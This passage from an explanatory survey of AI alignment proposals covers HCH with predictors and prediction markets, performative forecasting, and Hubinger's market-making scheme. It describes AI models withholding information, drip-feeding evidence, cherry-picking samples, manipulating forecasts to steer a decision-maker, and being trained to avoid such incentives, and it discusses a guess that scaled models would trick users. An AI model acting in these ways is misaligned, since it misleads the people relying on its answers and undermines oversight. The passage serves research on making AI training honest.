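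The other reply is to let everyone work and track what depends on what, as with persistent workspaces. If a copy has used the figure of 100 million and that figure later changes, the system marks his work as stale and someone checks it. Copies can still affect distant parts of the tree, but the people there will know that something has changed.

Lyu and colleagues built a system that combines elements of both. It decides on an order for the agents before they start, then lets them all work at once. When an agent changes something that a later agent has already read, the system notifies the later agent, which decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected part of its work. Every tool must save what it needs to undo its own changes, so the system can reverse changes that happen in the wrong order and reapply them. Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment,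 can't be undone, so an agent must wait to take them until all the agents before it have finished.

The system was tested on ten pairs of tasks, with ten trials of each pair. Agents without coordination passed 13% of the trials. Agents using the system finished 1.4 times as fast as agents working one after the other, but their pass rate was about five percentage points lower. In the five trials out of 100 that failed, an agent received a notification and wrongly decided that it didn't matter.

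Two traditional database methods saved little or no time. When agents locked whatever they were using, they often waited for each other, and the whole job went only 1.04 times as fast as working in turn. When an agent had to start again after every conflict, the job took longer than working in turn and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Lyu and colleagues built the pairs by hand so that they would conflict, so the 13% doesn't indicate how often uncoordinated agents fail in ordinary work.

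*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from a simpler rule for agents writing software in a shared workspace. Every file has a version number, and if a file that an agent has read changes before the agent saves its own work, the system rejects the work and shows the agent what changed. The agents also leave comments on the purpose of their code, because version numbers can't show that two agents have made incompatible assumptions.

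They tried this on 16 software projects, with a manager and up to four agents. In the table, the first number is the average share of tests passed per project, and the second is the share of all tests passed. Large projects have many more tests, so they dominate the second number.

| Model | One agent | Team with separate copies | Team with a shared workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4 / 20.7 | 63.8 / 24.6 | 82.5 / 46.2 |
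| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3 / 34.0 | 57.4 / 16.7 | 70.5 / 61.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2 / 26.8 | 44.0 / 18.5 | 63.2 / 32.3 |

The shared workspace beat separate copies on both measures with every model. The comparison with a single agent is less clear. With Qwen and DeepSeek, the single agent had the higher average per project, while the team did better on large projects. The team could also do more work, since the single agent had 100 steps, while each team member had 80 and the manager had another 50. The gap between the two kinds of team is therefore better evidence for sharing than the gap between a team and one agent.

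Version numbers would probably not have prevented the mix-up on the cluster. The service B had looked up hadn't changed when B created the trial copy, nor had the services on A's list when A made its repairs. The check would have caught the problem only if the list itself had a version number that changed when B added a service.

All such tracking depends on knowing what each agent has read. *S-Bus* reconstructs this automatically, but on one set of tasks it could account for only 26.1% of the agents' reads. In HCH with pointers, by contrast, the system can keep a complete list, because a copy can read only what he opens. The list doesn't show which items influenced his answer, so a cautious system would have someone check his work whenever any of them changed.

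## HCH with a prediction market in place of the perfect copy

The trees, chains and boards described so far all rely on perfect copies of Hugh. Christiano's three trainable versions replace the copies with a predictor (HCH^P), a reinforcement learner (max-HCH^A) or a prediction market (HCH^market), where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a given event happens. In each version, the real Hugh occasionally works on a question and can consult the stand-in, and his actions provide the feedback.

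### What each stand-in can learn from Hugh

Suppose someone asks which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to 8,051. Hugh can't find them in the time he has, but he could check a suggestion such as 83 × 97 within a minute.

The predictor P is trained to forecast what Hugh will say after consulting P. If it forecasts "I can't find any", Hugh reads this, searches for a while and says the same. The forecast was exactly right, so training doesn't push P to change it, even if P could easily have found the factors. The reinforcement learner A is trained to write answers that Hugh will rate highly, so training pushes it towards "83 × 97".

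This may be why Christiano expected more of max-HCH^A than of the other two. In the LessWrong version of *Humans consulting HCH*, his intuition is that HCH^P and HCH^market "probably can't" match what is inside them. In the Arbital version, he calls them only "much dicier", which is less pessimistic. He gives no argument for either view.

Christiano warned against confusing HCH^P with P's prediction of HCH. Similarly, max-HCH^A is different from a learner that tries to maximize the score the perfect, infinite HCH would give its output. Christiano thought maximizing HCH's score was much more likely to produce good actions, but the learner would get no feedback because nobody can find out what that score would be, whereas a real person who has consulted max-HCH^A can provide a score.

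The post *Predicting HCH using expert advice* shows that predicting Hugh's answers separately can give a different result from predicting them together. Suppose Hugh would answer either 0 to question a and 1 to question b, or 1 to a and 0 to b, and an imperfect predictor P assigns each case a probability of one half. P's best forecast for each question is then an even chance of 0 or 1, although P can predict with certainty that the two answers add up to 1. If we replace Hugh with P's forecasts and draw an answer to each question separately, the total is 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time.

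Training on single questions can't correct this, because each forecast is already as good as it can be. A test would have to ask the same Hugh several questions and compare his answers, and a large tree has far too many combinations to test. The post therefore drops the goal of predicting large trees of real Hughs and proposes treating the predicted Hughs as clones with slightly different personalities, who may disagree about their favourite colour but can still work together. According to the post, Christiano was optimistic that such a tree would be useful.

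### A market on Hugh's answers

Christiano's definition of HCH^market leaves open how the market works. Here is a simple design, meant only as an illustration:

1. When a question comes in, the organizers open a market with one contract for each possible answer. A contract pays $1 if Hugh gives that answer.
2. Traders buy and sell for an hour. The closing prices are the market's reply, so a price of $0.60 for "yes" means a 60% chance that Hugh would say yes.
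3. The organizers draw a random number. In 99 cases out of 100, they cancel all the trades and return everyone's money. In the remaining case, they give the question to Hugh.
4. Hugh can ask subquestions, which go through the same steps while his clock is stopped. He reads the closing prices and gives an answer, which settles the contracts on his own question.

The prices are right if, for every question q and answer a,

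$$p_a(q) = \Pr[H(q, p) = a].$$

This is the HCH equation for a Hugh whose answers may be partly random. Settling a question usually takes only one Hugh, because he sends his subquestions to the market instead of to more copies of himself.

Take the question "Is 8,051 prime?" No prime up to 13 divides it, and about 58% of numbers this size that pass this test are prime. Suppose "yes" opens at $0.58 and "no" at $0.42. A trader who knows that 83 × 97 = 8,051 buys 100 "no" contracts. Her buying pushes up the price, so she pays an average of $0.70 each.

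| What happens | Chance | What the trader gets for her $70 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organizers cancel the trades | 99% | $70 | $0 |
| Hugh works on the question and answers "no" | 1% | $100 | $30 |

In the second case, Hugh asks the market for two factors. The trader buys "83 × 97" there, and Hugh multiplies the numbers and gives his answer. The trader's expected gain on the first market is 30 cents, so she won't bother if finding the factors takes more than 30 cents' worth of work.

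The market therefore doesn't have to stay stuck as P did. While everyone expects Hugh to find no factors, contracts on "83 × 97" cost almost nothing, and a trader who knows the factors can make money by showing them to him.

Ordinary prediction markets often forecast more accurately than conventional methods, but mostly on events that their prices barely affect. In HCH^market, a trader can profit by changing what Hugh says. She helps him if she shows him a correct factor, but she would earn just as much by convincing him of something false.

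Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, discuss the same gap for predictors in general. A model that predicts the picture from a vault's security camera makes the same forecast whether the diamond will stay in the vault or a thief will steal it and put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. In HCH^market, Hugh's answer corresponds to the picture. They assume that a pure predictor is myopic, meaning that it makes each forecast as accurate as possible and doesn't choose early forecasts to make later ones easier, but traders who hold contracts on several questions have no reason to be myopic.

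### A market that learns

Logical induction is a theory of how market prices can come to reflect facts that nobody has worked out yet. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats beliefs about mathematical statements as prices. A share in "The 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proven statements. A trader is a rule that responds to each day's prices with orders to buy and sell. The market is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only limited losses. The paper shows that a computer can generate such prices and that many good properties follow from this one condition. For example, a price can't swing up and down forever, because some trader would keep buying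 low and selling high. If there is no quick way to guess distant digits of π, the price of "The nth digit is a 7" approaches $0.10 as n grows. A logical inductor's present prices also imply that its future prices will be better.

In the construction from *bounded oracle induction*, the traders are programs that can query the market, including the current day's prices, and the market combines what they do. Each trader is therefore a strategy for answering questions with the market's help, much as Hugh does with HCH's help. The oracle that makes these queries possible has to be bounded. An unlimited reflective oracle could report the result of any computation, however long, whereas each Hugh has only an hour or so and perhaps a budget for his subquestions.

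On any given day, the prices already reflect what traders do after reading them, which is the same self-consultation as in M(q) = H(q, M). After each day, the market gives more weight to traders who did well, so its methods for answering questions gradually improve. HCH can't improve this way because it copies one person at one moment. If Hugh is bad at splitting questions, every copy will always be bad at it. This is a weakness because nobody knows from the start how to split every question.

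However, logical induction doesn't offer a way to improve a particular person's thinking. It uses every efficient program as a trader, and nobody knows how to develop Hugh's thinking in the same way. HCH, by contrast, only requires someone who can ask him questions.

Another argument for HCH is safety. Logical induction works largely by trial and error, which eventually finds good strategies but rewards any strategy that makes money. A strategy with its own aims can trade well for a while and then do harm a limited number of times before it loses its influence. In HCH the aims can come from Hugh, who may keep such strategies out if he reasons well enough, but no theorem guarantees that his deliberation works. Deliberation and trial and error also overlap. People who weigh hypotheses and come to rely on those that predict well are using trial and error, and a logical inductor that thinks for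 longer is also deliberating.

Some bounded oracles can answer questions only about smaller computations, so a trader using one couldn't query the market it belongs to. *Bounded oracle induction* avoids this by using an oracle that covers programs with the same time limit as the ones they call. But its traders don't have to report what they believe. If both answers to a question are priced at 50% and a small trader thinks "yes" has a 60% chance, it does best by putting its whole dollar on "yes", for an expected return of $1.20. The bet moves the price in the right direction, but nobody can work out the trader's belief from it.

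### When the price changes the answer

Hugh reads the prices before he gives the answer they forecast. If he distrusts the market, and says "no" whenever the price of "yes" is above $0.50 and "yes" otherwise, then no price correctly forecasts his answer. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example with the same structure, in which a forecast of many Covid cases leads to social distancing and therefore to few cases.

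Random answers help here, as they do in HCH itself. If the organizers hide the price and show Hugh an answer drawn with the market's probabilities, a price of $0.50 is correct even if he always says the opposite of what he reads. Such a price is called a fixed point, which is a forecast that is correct given its own effect on the outcome.

There may be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability p of a run on a bank. Readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the chance of a run becomes

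$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 47.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 71.8% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-fulfilling. Suppose a market sets the forecast and has many traders, each too small to move the price. At 50% the contracts are slightly too expensive, so traders sell until the price falls to 10%. At 70% they are slightly too cheap, so traders buy until the price rises to 90%. Whether depositors panic therefore depends on which side of 60% the market opened. Hugh is in the depositors' position when he asks whether some medical advice is reliable and relies on the price because he can't judge the advice himself.

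A single powerful forecaster, by contrast, can earn more by giving an inaccurate forecast. A proper scoring rule pays forecasters so that honesty earns the most on average, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. The quadratic rule, for example, pays twice the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. In the bank example, an honest forecast of 10% or 90% earns 0.82 on average. Announcing that a run is certain earns 0.892, the most of any forecast, even though it overstates the chance of a run. It earns more because it makes a run 94.6% likely, which is higher than any other forecast would make it, and the rule pays more when the outcome is easy to predict.

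Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is normal. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where there is only one fixed point and the expert still scores better by reporting something else. Under fairly mild conditions, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. In their simulations with the quadratic rule, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. If a question has two possible answers and the forecast has only a limited effect, they can design a rule that makes the highest-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point. They prove that this is impossible for questions with three or more possible answers, which include most of what people would want to ask Hugh.

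These results assume the expert knows exactly how each forecast affects the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues find that prediction markets, by contrast, end at or near fixed points. This finding favours HCH^market over a single strategic predictor, as long as no trader is large enough to act like the expert.

### Paying for accuracy alone

Boeken and colleagues propose paying forecasters according to an unbiased estimate of the distance between the forecast and the probabilities that it brings about. For a yes-or-no question, two independent answers are enough for such an estimate. Write f for the published probability of "yes", and let y₁ and y₂ be 1 for each "yes" and 0 for each "no". If the score is −(f − y₁)(f − y₂), its average is

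$$-\big(f - \Pr[\text{yes after publishing } f]\big)^2.$$

The highest possible average is zero, and only a forecast that is a fixed point reaches it. In the bank example, announcing a certain run no longer gives the forecaster an advantage, but 10%, 60% and 90% all get the same average. The forecaster no longer has an incentive to steer towards a predictable outcome, but it has no incentive to choose a good one either.

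The estimate needs two outcomes under the same forecast. A bank can't have the same crisis twice, and a person who answers a question twice remembers the first time. A language model in Hugh's place could provide both outcomes by answering twice from the same saved state, as long as its answers are partly random.

Boeken and colleagues also consider forecasts that are conditional on the thing through which they affect the outcome. For example, a market could forecast what Hugh would say after reading a particular set of replies, rather than forecast his answer outright. If the forecast can affect his answer only through what he reads, and nothing else influences both, then exactly one conditional forecast is correct. But someone still has to choose which replies he reads, and forecasters may distort their forecasts to influence that choice. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring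 rules generally fail to prevent this, even when the forecasts are conditional.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates the problem with an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the model gives a single forecast, it scores best by predicting 70%, because these patients then get no extra care and mostly die, which is close to what it predicted. If the unit asks for one forecast with extra care and one without, the model scores best by giving the correct 90% for no extra care and a figure above 90% for extra care. The unit then withholds the extra care, so nobody finds out that the second forecast was false.

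Hudson's solution is to pay each of two or more forecasters their own score minus the average score of the others. If one of them steers the unit towards a more predictable outcome, everyone's score rises equally and nobody gains. With a suitable rule for combining the forecasts, the unit chooses the best option in every equilibrium. Hudson also proves that, unless the unit's preferences are built into the scoring rule, only this kind of zero-sum payment works.

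In a toy experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained without zero-sum payment learned to steer the decision-maker. The accuracy of their forecasts across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum payment, forecast accuracy and the decision-maker's results both kept improving.

The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. A market is also zero-sum between its traders, but they know different things, so a trader can profit from influencing Hugh. If only she has found an argument that will persuade him, the other traders haven't priced it in.

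### Questions that Hugh rarely settles

Subquestions create a further problem for the design with contracts on Hugh's answers. The organizers give the first question to Hugh with probability 1%. He asks a subquestion only if he receives that question, and the organizers give the subquestion to another Hugh with probability 1%. A particular subquestion one level down therefore has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being settled, and one two levels down has at most a 1 in a million chance. Before the first question closes, traders have almost no reason to study the deeper subquestions.

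Earlier work showed that a decision-maker can get honest forecasts for every option by giving each option some chance of being chosen. Hudson objects that as these chances become very small, training requires arbitrarily large amounts of data.

Poorly priced subquestions are also cheap to manipulate. Suppose a trader holds 100 contracts on "yes, 8,051 is prime", and the organizers have just given that question to Hugh, so $100 now depends on his answer. When he asks for two factors, she buys 1,000 contracts on "none found" at $0.60 to keep that answer at the top of the list. She can lose at most $600, and only if the organizers draw the subquestion, so her expected loss is at most $6. Traders who hold "no" contracts have just as much reason to trade against her, but the result may depend on who has more money to spend. Hugh can protect himself here by multiplying every pair of factors on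 the list, however low its price, but he has no such defence when he can't check the answers.

To make this trade unprofitable, the organizers would have to draw more than one in six subquestions. If each Hugh asks ten subquestions and there are ten levels, each first question that reaches Hugh would then take about 250 people on average, compared with 1.1 at a rate of 1% and over a billion for the full tree. But even drawing every subquestion wouldn't help if the Hugh who settles it also believes the price. He would answer "none found", and the trader would make money on both markets.

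## Market making: a predictor trained against an arguer

In HCH^market, a trader can make money by changing Hugh's mind, whether or not her argument is sound. Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* turns this incentive into a training scheme with two AI models, a predictor called M and an arguer called Adv. M predicts what Hugh will believe after hearing the arguments, and Adv looks for arguments that would prove the prediction wrong. After training, the developers keep only M. The hope is that once no argument can shift M's prediction, it matches what Hugh would believe if he had heard every argument.

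### One round of training

For a yes-or-no question, M gives the probability that Hugh will say yes. A round goes like this:

1. M reads the question and gives a probability p₀.
2. Adv reads the question, can put questions of its own to M, and writes an argument.
3. M reads the question again with the argument attached and gives a new probability p₁.
4. Adv and M continue in this way until M's predictions stop changing or the round reaches a set length.
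5. Hugh reads the question and all the arguments, and gives his own probability p*.

Training compares each of M's predictions with Hugh's final belief, and judges each argument by how far it moved M:

$$L_{M,t} = -p^*\log p_t - (1-p^*)\log(1-p_t), \qquad L_{\text{Adv},t} = -\,|p_{t+1}-p_t|.$$

M minimizes its loss by predicting p*, while Adv minimizes its loss by changing M's prediction as much as possible. M makes no prediction after the last argument, so p* can be used in place of that missing prediction.

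Suppose M starts at 0.58 on the earlier question, "Is 8,051 prime?" Adv writes "83 × 97 = 8,051", and M's prediction drops to 0.01. Hugh does the multiplication and is certain that the answer is no, so p* = 0. M's loss is 0.87 on its first prediction and 0.01 on its second, and Adv earns 0.57. Training then pushes M to predict no before anyone has mentioned the factors. Like a trader in HCH^market, Adv gains by showing Hugh the factors, so M doesn't get stuck as the predictor in HCH^P could.

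For questions with many possible answers, M gives a probability to every answer, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to Hugh's final one. Adv's loss becomes

$$L_{\text{Adv},t} = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(M(Q_{t+1})\,\|\,M(Q_t)\big),$$

where Q_t is the question with the first t arguments attached. The KL divergence measures how badly M's old prediction forecasts its new one, so it pays extra for surprises. If there are two possible answers, an argument that raises one of them from 50% to 90% earns 0.37, while an argument that raises it from 1% to 41% earns 1.22.

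### What a trader would earn

The name comes from a comparison with a prediction market. Suppose a contract on "yes" costs p dollars and pays $1 if the answer is yes. A trader has a budget B, too small to affect the price, and can do something that changes the true probability of yes to p_a. If this raises the probability, she first buys "yes" contracts, and otherwise she buys "no" contracts. Her expected return is

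$$B \cdot \max\left(\frac{p_a}{p},\ \frac{1-p_a}{1-p}\right).$$

With $10 and a price of $0.40, she can expect the following:

| New probability of yes | What she buys | Expected return | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 25 "yes" contracts | $17.50 | $7.50 |
| 40% (no change) | either | $10.00 | $0 |
| 10% | 16.7 "no" contracts | $15.00 | $5.00 |

Adv would get the same reward for moving M's prediction up or down by 30 points, whereas the trader does better by raising the probability. But the comparison depends only on a bigger move in the same direction earning a larger reward, which is true for both.

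If traders like her are present and the price still doesn't move, none of the actions open to them would change the probability much. A steady price therefore reflects what the probability would be after all those actions, even if nobody has taken them. In market making, the actions are arguments and the price is M's prediction of Hugh's belief. The analogy is imperfect because a round may end before Adv runs out of effective arguments.

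Hubinger notes that Katja Grace had proposed something similar in "How to buy a truth from a liar", where you pay a liar each time their information changes your mind. Christiano considered her idea but eventually gave it up, because the liar could earn the most by revealing information in tiny pieces.

### Belief after all arguments

HCH aims at the answer that copies of Hugh put together, while basic market making aims at the belief a single Hugh ends up with. In HCH, Hugh decides what to ask, and every reply comes from a copy who is trying to help him. In basic market making, he asks nothing and reads whatever Adv has chosen for its effect on M.

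Such a belief can be stable but wrong. Hubinger accepts that some false argument might convince Hugh more than any true one, even after Hugh has heard every counterargument. A commenter, Ofer, describes a cruder failure, in which Adv's first argument persuades Hugh to give an extreme answer and stop reading. M would learn to predict that answer, and no later argument could change it.

Hubinger nevertheless expected the result to be closer to Hugh's considered view than the outcome of a debate would be, because Adv can bring up anything that might convince Hugh, whereas two debaters present the best case for two positions. He later said in the comments that he didn't hold this view very strongly.

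Some beliefs also take a very long time to settle. One commenter imagines asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about it for centuries and are still confused. If every training round stops after, say, 20 arguments, M learns to predict what Hugh thinks after 20 arguments. On a question like this, his answer at that point may depend mostly on his background and temperament.

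Hubinger wants rounds to continue until M's predictions settle, but he says nobody can tell how M would handle questions that take far longer than any it was trained on. He guessed that scaling up the methods available at the time would produce a model that tries to trick its users. He offers market making as a good target for training but does not claim to know how to make a model reliably aim at it.

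### Adding up a list of numbers

Shah's main criticism in the comments is that Hugh can learn only a limited amount from arguments if he has no reason to trust the arguer. Suppose Hugh needs the sum of 1,024 numbers, and each argument can contain only a claim about the sum of two numbers. He then needs 1,023 arguments.

A debate takes about ten steps. One debater states the total for each half of the list, the other picks a half to dispute, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up. Market making can't use this shortcut, because Hugh can't check Adv's total for half the list. Hugh has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments themselves, while a debate judge only has to recognize the better of two arguments. Shah therefore puts market making at the complexity class NP. Adv finds a short proof, Hugh checks it, and M learns to predict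 the result.

Hubinger replied that Adv should be able to quote M's predictions on other questions, and he changed the procedure to allow this. Hugh can then solve the problem by listening to only two kinds of argument:

- If the list has one number a, Adv may write "The sum is a, because a is the only number."
- If the list is longer, Adv may write "The sum is z, because M's most likely answer is x for the first half and y for the second half, and x + y = z."

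For the list 12, 30, 7, 51, Adv can point out that M predicts a sum of 42 for the first half and 58 for the second, which gives 100. Hugh can check the addition, but M's predictions are his only evidence for 42 and 58.

The proof that Hugh gets the right total is by induction. M is unexploitable if no argument that Hugh would accept can change its predictions. For a list with one number, Adv can correct any wrong prediction by stating the number, so an unexploitable M must be right. Since M is right about one-number lists, the only argument Hugh accepts for the list 12, 30 is 12 + 30 = 42, which would change any other prediction. So M must also be right about this list, and by the same reasoning about the list 7, 51 and then the full list.

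An unexploitable M therefore gives the correct total before Adv has written anything. Adv can't earn any reward at that stage, but it still matters because it would correct any mistake. The scheme is also now much closer to HCH, because Hugh combines M's answers to smaller questions, although Adv decides which answers he sees.

### From sums to Turing machines

The same reasoning applies to the steps of a computation. Hubinger uses it in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* to prove that market making accesses EXP with plain text and R with pointers.

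The proof for R is simpler. As in strong HCH, each question describes a Turing machine's current situation and uses pointers for the tape. Hugh applies these rules:

- If the machine is about to halt, he listens only to an argument that gives the correct result, which he can look up in the machine's table of rules.
- If the machine isn't about to halt, he listens only to an argument that describes the next situation correctly and quotes M's prediction for it.

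In the toy machine from the proofs for weak HCH, state C with a 0 under the head leads straight to "accept". Adv can correct any other prediction, so an unexploitable M predicts "accept". One step earlier, the machine is in state B on a blank cell. The only argument Hugh will listen to describes the step to state C and quotes M's "accept", so M must predict "accept" here too. By induction on the number of steps left, the same reasoning extends to every machine that halts. For the original problem, Adv quotes M's prediction for the machine's starting situation.

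The EXP proof avoids pointers by asking about one step or cell at a time, as the proof for weak HCH does. Each argument contains M's predictions about the previous step. Adv can also find and name the step at which the machine halts, so Hugh doesn't have to work out how long the machine might run. Hubinger came up with this proof first and then adapted it for HCH.

| What Hugh accepts as evidence | Problems that market making can solve |
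|---|---|
| Only what he can check himself | NP, according to Shah |
| M's predictions as well, in plain text | At least EXP |
| M's predictions as well, with pointers | At least R |

Shah agreed that M could in principle solve any computable problem if training works and Hugh can trust M's predictions. His remaining objections are about whether training would produce such an M.

### Circular support and early mistakes

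Suppose M predicts that 8 − 5 = 2 and that 2 + 5 = 8. Adv can defend each claim by citing the other. Hugh finds nothing wrong with either argument, because each equation does follow from the other. Anyone can see that equations this short are wrong, so Shah asks us to imagine ones so long that Hugh can check only the step from one to the other.

Hubinger and Shah disagreed about whether Hugh could rule this out by insisting on ever smaller claims, just as they did about loops in HCH. But Shah also suggested that circles might not matter much, because there are usually many ways to argue for a true claim, and M would have to be wrong in a matching way along all of them for the false answer to survive. Both said they would like to see experiments.

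Debate has an advantage here because its transcript contains the whole chain of claims, so an opponent can point out a circular argument if it is short enough to fit. A quotation from M contains only a conclusion, so Hugh can't see what the conclusion depends on.

Even without circles, M makes many mistakes early in training. Adv can quote one of them, Hugh will answer as if it were true, and M will then learn from his answer. Suppose M is right about 90% of lists of a certain length, and its mistakes are independent. When Hugh adds M's totals for two such lists, both totals are right 81% of the time. If M becomes only as accurate as the answers it learns from, its accuracy falls to 66% when the list length doubles again and 43% after another doubling.

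One commenter is more hopeful, because Adv could correct a bad argument with a simpler one, such as "The last number is 12, and M thinks the others add up to 143, so the total is 155." If Hugh knows that a half-trained M is more reliable on easy questions, he should find this more convincing than an argument that refers to longer lists. Correct answers would then spread from short lists to long ones. Hubinger also suggests running the procedure on some of the subquestions, so that M gets direct feedback on the predictions that arguments rely on.

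These remedies make sense for summing a list, since a shorter list is obviously an easier case. The commenter concedes that they are much less natural when nobody can say what an easier case would be, which Shah considers the normal situation.

### Counting coins

Shah's other example doesn't depend on circles or mistakes. Someone flips 1,000 coins, and 540 land heads. M and Adv can see all the coins, but Hugh sees only the ones Adv shows him, one per argument, with ten arguments per round. He estimates the number of heads by adding the heads he has seen to half the number of coins he hasn't seen.

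Hugh's initial estimate is 500 heads. If Adv shows him ten random coins and six are heads, his final estimate is 6 + 990/2 = 501. M has access to the true number, 540, but training rewards it for predicting Hugh's final belief, so its best prediction is about 500. Each coin moves Hugh's estimate by half a head, and M can't predict which coin comes next, so its own prediction moves by nearly as much. Adv therefore receives a reward of about 0.5 for every argument. If M reported 540 throughout, Adv would receive no reward.

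Hugh could escape by accepting M's counts for parts of the row, as he did with sums. Shah agrees that a suitable strategy exists in this case, but doesn't think it's reasonable to assume Hugh would find one for every question.

Allowing more arguments might not help either. If Adv always showed Hugh every coin, M would learn to predict 540 at once, and Adv's reward would disappear. If Adv sometimes shows nothing, M can't reliably predict Hugh's final answer, so its predictions keep changing. Shah suspects that Adv would learn to withhold information for this reason, though he is less sure of this than he is about the case with only ten arguments.

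Adv can also mislead Hugh by choosing which evidence to show. In another of Shah's examples, Adv says that it picked two of 100 numbers at random and got 20 and 30, so the total should be about 2,500. In fact, 20 and 30 are among the largest of the 100 numbers, and the total is about 1,000. Hubinger replies that Adv gains nothing in the long run if another argument would undo the effect, because M learns to predict what Hugh will believe in the end. Shah answers that this works only if the round is long enough for both arguments.

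To help expose such tricks, Hubinger proposes saving a copy of Adv with each argument. A later Adv can question the copy and look for contradictions. If the later Adv proves that the numbers weren't a random sample, M's prediction swings back and the later Adv earns a large reward.

### What Hubinger means by myopic

To prevent Adv from withholding information, Hubinger says it has to be myopic, choosing each argument only for its immediate effect on M. If Adv shows Hugh ten coins at once, six of them heads, his estimate moves from 500 to 501. If it shows them one at a time, his estimate moves up or down by half a head each time, for a total movement of 5. An Adv that cares about its reward for the whole round would therefore show him the coins one at a time, as Grace's liar would.

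A myopic Adv would put all the evidence that moves Hugh's estimate in one direction into a single argument. Suppose an argument can include any number of coins, and M's predictions still follow Hugh's estimate. Adv first shows all 540 heads, which raises the estimate to 540 + 460/2 = 770, because Hugh treats the coins as if Adv had picked them at random. Adv's best next move is to show the 460 tails, which lowers the estimate to 540. Once M has learned how such rounds end, it predicts 540 from the start.

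Shah objected that withholding information can increase the reward even of an Adv that cares only about the current step. If M has adapted to an Adv that sometimes stays silent, that Adv can expect some reward at every step, whereas an Adv that always reveals everything gets none.

Hubinger replied that such an Adv isn't myopic in his sense, because it takes into account how its own usual behavior has shaped M's predictions. His myopic Adv treats M as given and picks the argument that changes M's prediction most right now. He compares this to causal decision theory, which considers only what an action brings about. Shah's Adv is closer to evidential decision theory, which also considers what an action indicates, such as what M must have learned to predict.

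The disagreement then turned to how to train a myopic Adv. Hubinger suggested starting with reinforcement learning that rewards each step separately, which gives Adv no incentive to plan ahead but doesn't guarantee that it won't. Shah thinks the scheme fails here, and guesses that M wouldn't learn to report the true number of heads even with unlimited data. Debate, by contrast, is a zero-sum game, so he thinks one could prove that training the debaters against each other reaches an equilibrium.

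Shah also worries that whenever M gets good at predicting Hugh's final belief, Adv can gain by switching arguments. This seems the harder problem for Hubinger, because Adv needs no foresight to do it. If a round is too short for Hugh to hear everything, M can learn any fixed pattern in Adv's arguments, and single-step rewards then favour whatever M fails to predict. Even if myopia is defined to exclude planning to be unpredictable, training can still make Adv unpredictable.

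M has to be myopic as well, because its predictions could affect whether they come true. One commenter imagines M telling Hugh to run out of the room. Hugh leaves without reading Adv's next argument, so M's prediction holds.

To enforce myopia, Hubinger adds a penalty to each model's loss equal to the probability that the model isn't myopic, as judged by Hugh with M's help. He expects this judgment to be easier in market making than in debate. A debater is allowed to plan within one debate but not across debates, so the overseer has to work out how far its plans reach. In market making, the overseer only has to detect whether a model plans beyond the current step. However, Hugh would rely on M's help to judge M itself, and Hubinger says it is still unknown whether this kind of oversight would work.

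### Paying for better decisions

Adv's reward depends on how much an argument changes M's prediction, whether the change is for better or worse. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, generalize market making to decisions of any kind and pay for improvement instead. Several copies of one model take turns to offer information or stay silent. After each turn, the human notes which action a_n they would now choose. At the end, they use everything they have heard to estimate how much each piece of information improved their choice. The reward for piece n is

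$$R_n = \mathbb{E}\big[U(a_n)-U(a_{n-1}) \mid \text{all the information}\big] - \text{cost}_n,$$

where U is how good an action turns out to be for the human.

An example shows why the human should wait until the end. Someone thinks an event has a 10% chance. A claim raises their estimate to 40%, but further context would lower it to 20%. If they pay for information as soon as they read it, and the payment is the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, the claim alone earns log 4, while the claim with its context earns log 2, half as much. The person providing the information therefore earns more by leaving out the context.

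Even with payment at the end, the copies may not reveal the best information. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that in equilibrium only the first copy offers any information. It picks the piece that looks most valuable by itself among those that no later copy can profitably follow up. Suppose the human leans towards action A, although B is better. A cheap piece of information favours B, another cheap piece seems to refute it, and the reply that would settle the matter in favour of B costs 100. The first copy expects the refutation and stays silent, so the human chooses A. The loss can be as large as the cost of defending the truth. They hope to prove that it can't be much larger, but haven't done so.

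### Tests with language models

Few people have followed up the original proposal. In March 2025, the AI Alignment Forum's page *Market making (AI safety technique)* was a stub that listed three posts. *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024), an early attempt at an implementation, showed that freely available language models could play both roles, but it left out the training. Holmes describes it as a toy that can't show whether the scheme works.

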